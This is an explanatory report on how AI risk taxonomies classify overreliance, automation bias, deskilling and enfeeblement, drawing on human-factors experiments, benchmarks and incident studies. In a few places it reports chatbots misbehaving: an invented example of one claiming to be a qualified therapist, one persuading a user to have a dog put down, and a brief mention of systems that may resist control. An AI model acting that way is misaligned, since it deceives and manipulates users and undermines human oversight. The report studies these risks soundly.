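# Overreliance and Loss of Human Agency in AI Risk Taxonomies

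## What overreliance, loss of agency and enfeeblement mean

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means relying on an AI system more than its reliability warrants, or coming to depend on it. Loss of human agency means that people become less able to form their own judgements, or to make and carry out their own decisions. Enfeeblement extends the same worry to humanity as a whole, which would gradually lose the ability to run its own affairs as it hands more of them to machines. Broad taxonomies of AI risk usually include some form of these risks, but they put them in different categories and describe them as anything from a user's mistake to a danger to whole societies.

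Four such lists can be compared. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, sets out a taxonomy of harms from systems that produce text, images, audio and video. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched the AI Risk Repository in 2024, and a panel of experts assigned severity figures to its categories in 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the most capable systems, with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies. The European Union's AI Act came into force in 2024 and is the only one of the four that imposes legal duties.

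### Four harms that lists tend to merge

Suppose a ship's officer steers by an electronic position display. One night the display is wrong, and the officer sees a buoy where none should be but keeps following the display. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, even when it is wrong. Now suppose the display is always right, and the officer stops taking bearings by hand and forms a habit of dependence. Ten years later the officer tries to take a bearing and does it badly. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice once a machine does the task. It would become enfeeblement only if no officer on any ship could take a bearing, schools had stopped teaching it, harbours ran on timetables that only machine-steered ships could keep, and something similar had happened in hospitals, courts and ministries, so that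 people could not take the work back even if they decided to.

The idea of automation bias comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, particularly research on cockpits in the 1990s. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka separates omission errors, where people miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for the neglect of automation that would help.

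*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a real example of each failing. After the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

One of Skitka's experiments shows how easily automation bias can arise. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something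 that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed them.

The students had practised the full task for ten minutes, too little time to form a deep habit or lose a skill, so automation bias can occur without either. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, yet they still relied on it too much. This is awkward for any definition of overreliance based on what people believe about a machine.

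Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Bengio and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They find that its size and persistence vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions, and that making users think slowly can counteract some of the mental shortcuts behind it. Both could be right if warning people does little to reduce the bias and changing their working conditions does more.

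Dependence is harder to fault, because a person can depend heavily on a system that is reliable enough to justify it. Bengio and colleagues discuss dependence partly as cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to other people or outside systems. Offloading frees attention and saves time, and people often delegate to AI because it is convenient. The harm comes if the system changes, fails or disappears, or if the person has meanwhile lost the underlying skill.

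There is some direct evidence of skill loss. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The researchers had to remove the AI to see the drop, so a hospital that kept using it might not notice. This is one study over a few months, and we can infer little from it about whether the skill would return with practice.

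No comparable measurement exists for enfeeblement. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways individual losses might harm a society. Weaker decision-making skills might leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors, and many small losses might add up across economic and political systems until they cross some threshold. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and add that researchers lack methods to detect such effects. Individual losses also don't automatically become a collective one. Most city dwellers could not grow their own food, but humanity has not lost agriculture, because other people still farm. Whether a society is enfeebled depends on whether somebody keeps the ability to take over and whether institutions could call on them in time.

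Passive loss of control is a related term for when people stop overseeing AI systems effectively without the systems resisting oversight. If a ministry's staff stop checking an automated system, the ministry has passively lost control of it, even if the staff all remember how to check. The ministry would be enfeebled once its staff were no longer able to check the system.

Weidinger and colleagues treat agency and autonomy as one idea. Their category of "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms" covers systems that compromise human agency. Bengio and colleagues separate the two, defining autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that requires both authenticity (values and motives that are one's own) and agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices), both of which depend on competence. On either usage, relying on a machine is different from losing agency. Someone who weighs the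 options and then hands a tax return to an AI system relies on it heavily but exercises agency in doing so. When a bank's software turns down a loan applicant, the applicant has fewer choices than before without having relied on the software. Reliance can reduce agency when it weakens supervision. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that automation bias has this effect because it erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

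### What a risk taxonomy settles

A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of kinds of risk, with rules for what belongs under each. Its writers have to decide what counts as a single harm, what causes it, and where to draw the line between one kind and the next. Skitka's flight experiment would be classified quite differently depending on these choices.

Each student faced 100 events. Those with the aid got about 11 wrong and those without it about 16, so the aid made flying safer if harm means mistakes of any kind. But on the 12 events where the aid itself failed, students who had it made about six mistakes and students who did not made almost none. A taxonomist who counts machine errors that people fail to catch will see a new kind of harm here and want a category for it.

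Classification also depends on the choice of cause. An error that a user accepts can go under malfunction (the system was wrong), human–computer interaction (the user did not check) or working conditions (the employer allowed thirty seconds a case). All three descriptions may be true, but each points to a different remedy.

A taxonomy's headings then shape what people measure. Weidinger and colleagues gathered the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023 and sorted them under six areas of harm. They found 83 for representation harms, such as stereotyping, but especially thin coverage of three areas, including human autonomy and integrity. That gap would have been hard to see without a heading for autonomy. A high count can still overstate how well an area is covered, since many of the 83 evaluations tested the same few biases.

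Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's Act names. The Act does not name the opposite tendency, which is to reject good advice from a machine.

### Likelihood and severity

Safety specialists use "risk" to mean the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity, which is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The legal definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page has this form, and Bengio and colleagues define risk in nearly the same way.

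Neither definition fixes how to combine the two. The simplest method is to multiply:

risk = probability × severity

A severity score, however carefully experts arrive at it, is not an estimate of risk, because it leaves out how likely the harm is. A harm with a one-in-two chance of happening this year and a severity of 2 has an expected severity of 1, and so does a harm with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a severity of 1,000. In a table of severities alone, the second would score 500 times higher.

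Whether an aid helps overall also depends on how severe the mistakes are. In the flight experiment, the aid spared students about eleven mistakes on ordinary events but led them to make about six extra on the events where it failed. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally bad, but a net harm if a mistake where the aid failed is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one. This is rough arithmetic on Skitka's averages, and an experiment with students at desktop computers cannot show which side of that threshold a real cockpit falls on. In practice, the rare, odd event that an aid fails to recognise may well be the dangerous one.

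The four harms differ in likelihood and severity. Automation bias is common in experiments, but most single instances probably do little damage. Enfeeblement would be about as severe as a harm can be, but no one has a well-founded estimate of its probability. A list that gives both a single rating under "overreliance" hides these differences.

### Questions to put to each framework

Since the frameworks divide the ground differently, it helps to ask the same things of each.

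The harm often falls on someone other than the person who relies on the AI. When a doctor accepts a wrong reading from an AI system, the patient suffers. Deskilling hurts the worker first, and later whoever needs that worker. Enfeeblement would hurt people who never chose to use the systems.

These harms develop at different speeds. Accepting a wrong output takes seconds, the clinicians' loss of skill showed up within months, and enfeeblement would presumably take years or generations. Slow harms are easy to miss. Weidinger and colleagues note that some effects on users appear only over time, so evaluators have to follow people for long periods to find them.

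These harms differ in how easily they can be reversed. A patient can sometimes get a second opinion, and a lost skill may return with practice if somebody is left to teach it. Enfeeblement is harder to reverse because people would have lost the capacity they need to recover. According to Bengio and colleagues, one of the main difficulties for policymakers is that nobody can yet tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change.

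Severity ratings can't be compared directly when they apply to different units. A rating for one user's mistake is on a different scale from a rating for a society's dependence on AI, even when both run from "minor" to "catastrophic".

Laux and Ruschemeier review the factors that psychologists have linked to automation bias and find that the company that builds a system controls some of them, namely its interface and instructions, while the organisation that uses it controls others, namely workload, training and the working environment. A framework that makes only one party responsible for addressing automation bias may therefore choose one that controls only some of the causes. The case for making individual users responsible is weaker still if Parasuraman and Manzey are right about training.

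### Three meanings of "systemic"

The word "systemic" turns up in three of the four frameworks and means something different in each.

Weidinger and colleagues evaluate AI systems at three layers: capability (what the system does on its own), human interaction (what happens when people use it) and systemic impact (what happens to society, the economy and the natural environment). Evaluators can examine the same risk at every layer. With misinformation, for example, they can test whether a system produces falsehoods, whether people believe them, and whether trust in shared media suffers. Weidinger and colleagues give overreliance as an example for the human-interaction layer, but evaluators can also study its effects on society.

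Bengio and colleagues use "systemic" for risks that arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, rather than directly from what AI can do. These include risks to human autonomy and effects on jobs. A harm can be systemic in this sense even if it affects one person at a time.

The EU's term is narrower and has almost the opposite sense. The European Commission's page defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to things like public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. Bengio and colleagues note the mismatch in their glossary. They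 report the clinicians' loss of skill in their chapter on systemic risks, but an aid that only spots tumours could not pose a systemic risk in the EU's sense, because it is not a general-purpose model.

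## DeepMind's harm taxonomy: overreliance at the point of use

DeepMind's lists of AI harms first included overreliance in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes 21 risks from language models, the systems behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting what words come next. It sorts these risks into six areas, one of which, "Human-Computer Interaction Harms", covers harms from users who trust a language model too much or treat it as human. Users may anthropomorphise chatbots that sound human, which means crediting them with human traits, and the paper lists overreliance as a possible result.

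People are used to talking with other people, so a program that converses well seems to have human qualities such as empathy, sound reasoning or a stable identity. Users then overestimate what it can do and rely on it where it may fail. In the paper's invented example, an anxious user asks for a therapist or a friend, and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified therapist. This can happen even if users don't believe the chatbot is human. Kim and Sundar (2012), cited by Weidinger and colleagues, found that people respond more socially to human-like chatbots even when they know they are talking to a machine, and find what these chatbots tell them more credible.

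The user may then act on a wrong answer that proper checking would have caught. People who think a program has intentions may also hold it responsible for its mistakes and overlook the company that built it.

Human-like design can't be the whole cause, though, because Skitka's students and the crew of the Royal Majesty relied too much on systems that had nothing human about them. Making chatbots less warm would therefore remove only part of the problem. The 2021 account adds to the older research by describing reliance that starts from loneliness or affection.

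The same list puts closely related harms in other categories. If a chatbot tells someone with symptoms of an aneurysm that he is probably hungover, and he believes it, the harm counts as misinformation. If call-centre workers spend their days checking a machine's replies, with less freedom and little chance to develop their skills, the harm counts under "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms". If a campaigner simulates someone's writing style to manipulate that person, the threat to their autonomy counts as malicious use. Overreliance covers the remaining cases, where the harm starts with the user's mistaken beliefs about the machine.

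Weidinger and colleagues finished this list in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. They left out risks from superintelligence and risks that depend on capabilities several years away, which excluded any form of enfeeblement that would need much more capable systems.

### From human-like machines to dependent people

In 2023, when Weidinger and colleagues extended the taxonomy to systems that produce images, audio and video, they dropped its human–computer interaction area. They moved overreliance to human autonomy and integrity harms and redefined it as "causing people to become emotionally or materially dependent on the model". Their example is skill atrophy, such as weaker critical thinking, from excessive use.

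DeepMind's definition of overreliance differs from the one in human-factors research because it does not mention how reliable the system is. Someone who depends on a system that is always right would count as overreliant, but Skitka's students would not, since they had no time to become dependent. The example also includes skill atrophy, or deskilling, which is a separate harm because a worker whose employer imposes the software can lose a skill without feeling attached to the software.

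The new definition has an advantage for evaluators, who can ask whether people have become dependent on a chatbot without judging how much reliance it warrants. That judgment would be difficult because a chatbot answers questions on almost any subject and is more reliable on some than on others. But the definition also includes harmless cases, since many people are materially dependent on calculators and would not call this an injury.

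Human-like design no longer appears in the definition. In the main text, Weidinger and colleagues still give human-like cues as a cause of overtrust, and they mention overreliance and overtrust together as effects that experiments could detect.

The other three risks in the area are violation of personal integrity, persuasion and manipulation, and misappropriation and exploitation. Examples include a nonconsensual deepfake (a synthetic image, video or recording of a real person) and an image generator trained on an artist's work without permission. In all four risks, people lose control of something that ought to be theirs, whether a face, a decision, a skill or a body of work. But people become dependent only on systems they use, while the victim of a deepfake may never have used one. A count of "autonomy harms" could therefore rise steeply because of deepfakes alone, even if people's dependence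 on AI stayed the same.

### Harms without severities

Neither list ranks its harms by severity. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They classed overreliance as anticipated, which meant that further work was needed to establish how likely it was and when it mattered. The 2023 table defines each risk, gives an example, and marks whether the example is real or hypothetical. The skill atrophy example is the only hypothetical one of the four in its area. The clinicians' loss of skill is now a real example, although their aid was not a chatbot.

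These marks record whether anyone has seen a harm, not how severe it is. The 2023 table lists dependence alongside deepfakes, fraud and carbon emissions without showing which of them the researchers thought worst. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a later DeepMind paper with many of the same authors, treats severity as something to measure, together with likelihood and how a harm affects different groups. On this approach, the taxonomy names the harms and evaluators must assess how serious each one is.

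### Does the harm reach society?

The 2023 taxonomy's summary of the autonomy area covers systems "compromising human agency, or circumventing meaningful human control". The second phrase could extend the harm beyond individual users, for example to a ministry whose staff no longer supervise its software effectively. But none of the four risks listed in the area describes anything like that, and Rauh and colleagues later removed the phrase. Their definition covers damage to human agency and self-determination and the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities, which focuses the area more on the individual mind.

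The same table includes societal versions of other harms. Under misinformation, it has separate entries for people coming to hold false beliefs, the erosion of trust in public information, and the pollution of public sources such as Wikimedia. Overreliance has only one entry. The closest entry to a collective form of it is in the socioeconomic area, where synthetic works displace original ones and so hold back human creativity. If every hospital in a country lost the ability to read scans without AI, this would fall under the taxonomy as many cases of dependence, with no category for the combined result.

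Weidinger and colleagues could reply that a harm can grow without changing category. They expect risks to take new forms as systems become more capable while the underlying area stays the same, and give bias in language systems as an example. Enfeeblement would then be a late stage of overreliance. This explanation works if societies lose abilities because individuals do. But a society can also lose a skill because employers stop hiring trainees. The experts keep their skills until they retire, younger people never learn them, and no one has become dependent on a model in the sense of the 2023 definition.

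### What evaluators could measure at each layer

The evaluation framework gives more scope for studying effects on society than the list of harms does. Evaluators can assess any harm at the layers of capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Weidinger and colleagues say that no layer is more important than another and that the boundaries between them are blurry. For overreliance, the layers would look roughly like this.

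At the capability layer, evaluators could test whether a system sounds equally sure of right and wrong answers, claims qualifications it lacks, or encourages people to treat it as a partner. These are warning signs, but they don't show that anybody relies on the system.

Evaluation at the human-interaction layer always needs human participants. A simple experiment would plant errors in an assistant's answers and count how often people accept them:

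overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ wrong outputs shown

By this measure, Skitka's students had an overreliance rate of about 65% on the aid's wrong recommendations. Researchers would also need to count the correct outputs that people reject, because a participant who rejects everything has an overreliance rate of zero but gets no benefit from the aid.

An experiment like this detects automation bias. Detecting dependence, as the 2023 taxonomy defines it, would require a longer study, like the one of the clinicians. Companies could also monitor how people use a released product, but heavy use doesn't necessarily indicate dependence, since someone who opens an assistant forty times a day may be unable to work without it or may find it useful.

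At the systemic layer, Weidinger and colleagues suggest staged releases, impact assessments and forecasts. For example, a health service could introduce an assistant in some regions two years before others, then compare how many staff can still do the work unaided and how many trainees learn to do so. A loss of skill too small to detect in any one doctor might be visible across a region.

At every layer, reducing a broad harm to a number loses information. A test may capture only part of the harm, or its results may not carry over to other settings. Weidinger and colleagues advise comparing several measures of the same harm. For dependence, that might mean comparing test results, usage records and people's own reports, and a disagreement between them would be informative. In Skitka's experiment, students' opinion of the aid was a poor guide to how far they followed it, which is a reason not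 to rely on self-reports alone.

Weidinger and Isaac (2023) write in the DeepMind blog post *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that companies that build models are best placed to evaluate capability, application developers and public authorities to evaluate human interaction, and broader public stakeholders to evaluate systemic impact. Evaluating overreliance at the point of use would therefore fall mainly to application developers and public authorities. Employers have no separate role in this scheme, although they may be the only ones who can ask staff to work without the system for a week to observe the effects.

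### How few evaluations existed

DeepMind's 2023 survey of existing evaluations found very few at the layers where overreliance would appear. According to Weidinger and Isaac, 85.6% of the evaluations concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

Rauh and colleagues repeated the survey with a more systematic search. They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' technical documents, and invited submissions from other researchers. They found more than 200 evaluations published up to 15 December 2023, including 95 for representation and toxicity harms. Coverage was especially thin for human autonomy and integrity, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. The three thinnest areas in the earlier survey also included autonomy, but had information and safety harms in place of malicious use.

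One strength of the few evaluations of autonomy was that they looked at users or society more often than evaluations in most other areas did. This makes sense because the harm is hard to see in a model's output.

Rauh and colleagues sorted evaluations by the six broad areas, not by the risks within each, so the survey doesn't show how many dealt with dependence. They also counted only evaluations already applied to a generative AI system. This excluded decades of experiments on automation bias, including Skitka's, and may make the field look emptier than it is. In 2023, researchers had few ready-made tests of overreliance on chatbots, but they could borrow many designs from those experiments.

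### HumanAgencyBench

An outside team has since built a test, *HumanAgencyBench*, that covers part of this gap. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in their environment. They chose six behaviours by which an assistant might support that capacity and tested 25 language models on them.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
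|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Weighs an odd personal value, such as a love of palindromes, against an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Sends a dense paragraph with one false statement in it and asks for nothing | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | 33.5% |
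| Maintain Social Boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks a question that leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |

For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages and scored them for quality. The team kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters of similar messages and took the most typical one from each. Another OpenAI model, o3, then marked every reply, starting from ten points and deducting points for listed faults.

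In one test, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as she adds variables to a model, and requests guidance without a direct explanation. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored ten after asking her what the measure penalises and suggesting a small experiment with random variables. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer outright and scored zero after 18 points in deductions.

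Deferring decisions, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries are most closely related to overreliance. Assistants asked to make a life decision typically expressed hesitation but still recommended something. Assistants asked to help someone learn typically gave a step-by-step explanation that ended with the answer.

Newer models scored higher on some behaviours and lower on others. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% on asking clarifying questions, while the newest scored between 62% and 81%. On keeping social boundaries, Anthropic's scores fell from between 89% and 94% for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for its Claude 4 models. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but came last at respecting users' unusual values, with 25.1%. xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly involve going along with the user and worst on deferring decisions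 and keeping social boundaries, which require an assistant to refuse something.

These last results point to a problem with the idea of agency. An assistant can support people's agency by doing what they ask, or by refusing to let them hand over decisions they ought to make themselves. The two conflict when a tired user asks an assistant to decide whether she should leave her job. Sturgeon and colleagues favor refusal here but side with the user in the palindrome test, and they accept that others may judge differently. An experienced user may prefer a quick answer over a clarifying question, and people who sign up for a companion app presumably want companionship. For these reasons, the researchers discourage treating the scores as a ranking or a target.

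They also checked o3's marking against people by having 468 online workers assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual workers agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. This gap is partly because the workers disagreed so much with each other. When the team looked at disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to agree with o3, but this is weaker support because o3 was applying a marking scheme that the team had written.

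The benchmark's larger limitation as a measure of overreliance is that no real user takes part. It belongs to the capability layer of DeepMind's scheme, even though the harm it concerns arises in use. It can show that an assistant withheld an answer, but not that the student learned more as a result, and Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials to test this. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5, date from 2025, so the scores are better evidence of how agency support varies than of how today's assistants behave.

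Every test also consists of a single message in English, whereas dependence builds up over many conversations. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for human-like AI, describes exchanges in which each reply was fluent, warm and appropriate, but the sequence as a whole harmed the user's beliefs, attachments and capacity to act. If that is right, a judge who marks replies one at a time could give each of them full marks and miss the harm. The framework also lists autonomy harms, in which reliance wears away judgement, among risks that go beyond the familiar categories of toxicity, bias and hallucination. Those categories do match what most evaluators measure, but DeepMind's 2021 list already included overreliance on human-like systems.

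### What incident reports leave out

Reports of actual harm let researchers study the problem without simulating users. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. They combined DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy, which the MIT researchers also drew on for their repository, with a list of harms by Abercrombie and colleagues. Two researchers then revised the combined list as they read the incidents. They turned privacy from a single harm into a category, added one that neither list contained ("Overburdening ecosystems"), and finished with 41 harms in 12 categories.

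Most of the incidents arose from the way people used the systems, often maliciously, and most of the victims were people other than the user. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which the vast majority of victims were users. Li and colleagues' finding fits deepfakes and fraud better than it fits dependence, which hurts the user first.

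A more basic reason to expect few cases of dependence in such data is that both databases define an incident as a single event, and one adds that it must be sudden. Li and colleagues warn that harms which accumulate over months or years are unlikely to appear, and their preprint gave the loss of critical thinking as an example. They also recorded at most two harms per incident, keeping the most severe as judged by how many people were affected and how badly. One user's growing dependence would often rank lower on both criteria.

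One of their cases is hard to classify even though the event is clear. A chatbot convinced its user to have their dog put down. The reports did not establish whether this was the wrong decision, so the researchers assumed the worst, as their rule for such cases required. In everyday terms the owner relied too much on a machine, but under DeepMind's 2023 definitions the case would count as persuasion if the chatbot had pushed the owner into the decision, and as misinformation if it had given false information about the dog's condition. It would count as overreliance only if the owner had already come to depend on the chatbot, which a news report about a single decision would rarely reveal.

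## The MIT AI Risk Repository: one category for reliance, one for lost agency

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into a database. Its sources include DeepMind's 2021 and 2023 lists and the incident study by Li and colleagues. The database has separate categories for overreliance and for loss of agency.

### How a risk gets into the database

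In April 2024 the researchers searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. Records found through citations and experts brought the total to 17,288. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices and showed them the most likely candidates first. They accepted 43 documents, and recommendations from experts and the public have since added 31 more.

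To qualify, a document had to propose its own classification of AI risks and cover more than one sector and more than one kind of risk. Parasuraman and Manzey's review and Laux and Ruschemeier's article would not qualify because each deals with a single problem. The evidence on automation bias is therefore mostly outside the repository. The repository collects broad lists of AI risks, which may cover overreliance in a single line.

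The researchers then copied out each risk in its authors' own words. They counted both categories and sub-categories, so a framework with one heading and four risks beneath it can supply five entries. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the growth in rounded figures:

| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | about 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 |
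| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 |

The additions sum to more than 1,725, so they are only a rough guide, but the first 43 frameworks supplied about 18 risks each and the nine added in April 2025 about 67 each. The database grew so much that spring because the new documents split risks finely, so a larger total does not necessarily mean greater concern.

### Two ways of sorting, one of them from DeepMind

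Slattery and colleagues sort every risk twice, once by cause and once by the kind of harm.

The causal scheme classifies each risk by "entity" (whether a human or an AI system causes it), "intent" (whether the outcome was expected), and "timing" (whether it occurs before or after deployment). Each of the three has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or fit more than one answer. The researchers based the first version on a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy on how AI systems become dangerous, then revised it over three rounds of trial coding.

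The second scheme, the domain taxonomy, began with DeepMind's work. The researchers chose a 2022 conference paper by Weidinger and colleagues, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, because it covered many risks and because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their review. Its six areas are much like those in the 2021 list. The researchers tried to sort their collection into these areas, revised the list to fit the rest, and repeated the process. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition or weak governance. The final list has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the new seventh domain covers AI system safety.

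The MIT AI Risk Repository keeps human–computer interaction as domain 5. DeepMind dropped that heading in 2023 and moved overreliance to an area about human autonomy. The repository leaves overreliance under human–computer interaction and covers autonomy there too, in a second subdomain.

### The two definitions compared

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's public page, gives a short definition of each subdomain.

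| | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "Users" | "Humans" |
| What starts it | Treating AI systems as human, trusting them or relying on them | Handing key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems making decisions |
| What it leads to | "Emotional or material dependence", and unsuitable relationships or expectations | Less human control and autonomy |
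| How people suffer | Manipulation by people who exploit their trust, harm in critical situations, reduced autonomy, weaker social ties | Feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, becoming "cognitively enfeebled" |

The difference in the first row affects which cases each subdomain covers. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's software is not a user of that software and has not relied on it, so 5.1 does not apply. But 5.2 does, because its definition includes AI systems making decisions. That half of the definition requires no interaction between the person and the machine, which is odd for a subdomain of human–computer interaction.

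The short definition of 5.1 does not require the reliance to be unjustified. "Emotional or material dependence" is close to the wording of DeepMind's 2023 definition, which Slattery and colleagues also consulted, and it raises the same problem with calculators. The longer description in their paper adds the missing condition by referring to users who trust or rely on AI systems "beyond their actual capabilities". A coder using the short definition might therefore include justified reliance that the longer description would exclude.

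"Unsafe use" extends 5.1 to single mistakes as well as long habits. In the paper's example, a person in a mental health crisis asks a chatbot for psychotherapy and gets destructive advice. This person has formed a connection with the chatbot, but a stranger who asked it once could suffer the same harm. Automation bias presumably belongs here too, though it appears in neither definition.

The three outcomes in 5.2 are quite different. Feeling disempowered is a state of mind, and people can lose control of their affairs without feeling disempowered. Losing the ability to shape one's life is an actual loss of options. Being "cognitively enfeebled" means losing mental capacity. According to the longer description, people who leave creative and analytical work to AI will practise it less and may become worse at thinking critically and solving problems on their own.

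That is deskilling applied to thought, which differs from the enfeeblement of a whole society. A country full of sharp, independent thinkers could still be unable to run its power grid without AI.

The domain descriptions help explain why both subdomains are in domain 5. The public page describes domain 5 as "problematic relationships between humans and AI systems", and domain 6 as AI's impact on society, the economy, governance and the environment. Someone who delegates a decision to an AI system has a relationship with it, and a decline in thinking skills affects the individual. The case for domain 6 is that large-scale delegation changes institutions as well as people, and the paper's description of 5.2 ends with a passage on this.

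### One risk, one subdomain

Slattery and colleagues say that many risks belong to more than one domain, but they coded each risk in the database under the single most relevant subdomain.

A framework might list a risk called "Overreliance on AI system undermining user autonomy". "Overreliance" fits 5.1 and "user autonomy" fits 5.2, but the definition of 5.1 also ends with a warning that overreliance can compromise autonomy. The repository's design favours 5.2, because Slattery and colleagues meant the causal scheme to record what leads to a risk and the domain taxonomy to record the resulting harm, which in this title is the lost autonomy. But a coder could reasonably think that the title is mainly about reliance and choose 5.1.

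Whichever subdomain the coder picks, the other's total is one lower than it might have been, and the totals don't show that the risk could have gone in either. The causal scheme makes such doubt more visible, because coders put a risk that fits two answers under "other". The domain taxonomy has no such option.

The repository seems to have placed loss of skill in one subdomain or the other according to what each source called it. DeepMind's 2023 list gives skill atrophy, such as weaker critical thinking, as its example of overreliance, and the repository has entries from that list under 5.1 and none under 5.2. A 2023 article on ChatGPT by Nah and colleagues has entries under 5.2 and none under 5.1, although Slattery and colleagues cite it for the same worry, a decline in critical thinking.

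This happens because the researchers chose to code risks as the original authors presented them, to avoid reading their own views into the text. That choice protects against one kind of bias, but it carries the authors' inconsistent vocabulary into the totals, even though sorting out that vocabulary was a main reason for building the repository.

A single reviewer coded each risk and took doubtful cases to the team. Slattery and colleagues recommend testing whether outsiders would code the risks the same way, but have not yet done so. I expect coders would agree less often on whether a risk belongs in 5.1 or 5.2 than on whether it counts as, for example, environmental harm.

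### Who mentions reliance, and who mentions lost agency

Slattery and colleagues report that 5.1 accounts for 4% of the risks they could classify and 5.2 for 3%. Their more detailed percentages, which are also rounded, give estimated totals of 60 entries for 5.1 and 46 for 5.2. Moving five entries from one category to the other would change the count for 5.2 by about a tenth.

Entries under 5.1 appear in 33% of documents and entries under 5.2 in 34%, but these are mostly different documents. Of the 38 that mention either harm, 11 mention both, 13 have entries only under 5.1, and 14 have entries only under 5.2.

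Among the nine frameworks added in December 2025, a report on public chatbots from MITRE, an American research organisation, and a paper on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies have entries under 5.1 only. Three others have entries under 5.2 only: a British government paper on the most advanced AI, a paper on catastrophic risks, and a risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Researchers who start from products seem to worry about how people use them, while those who start from very capable systems seem to worry about people giving up agency. Nah's article on ChatGPT is an exception, since it is about a product but falls under 5.2.

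### Where the society-wide versions go

The repository has no subdomain for a society that can no longer manage without AI. Several subdomains cover parts of the idea.

| Subdomain | The part it covers | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Organisations hand control to AI systems | 34% | 3% |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | A few companies or governments gain control over everyone else | 41% | 4% |
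| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | People value human skills less, and skilled industries suffer | 32% | 2% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | Systems act against people and may resist control | 49% | 7% |

The longer description of 5.2 comes closest to enfeeblement. Organisations may hand control to AI systems to keep up with competitors or cut costs. If enough do so, and the automated decisions are opaque and hard to challenge, many people could lose their jobs and the public could feel increasingly helpless. The description doesn't address whether people could reverse the change.

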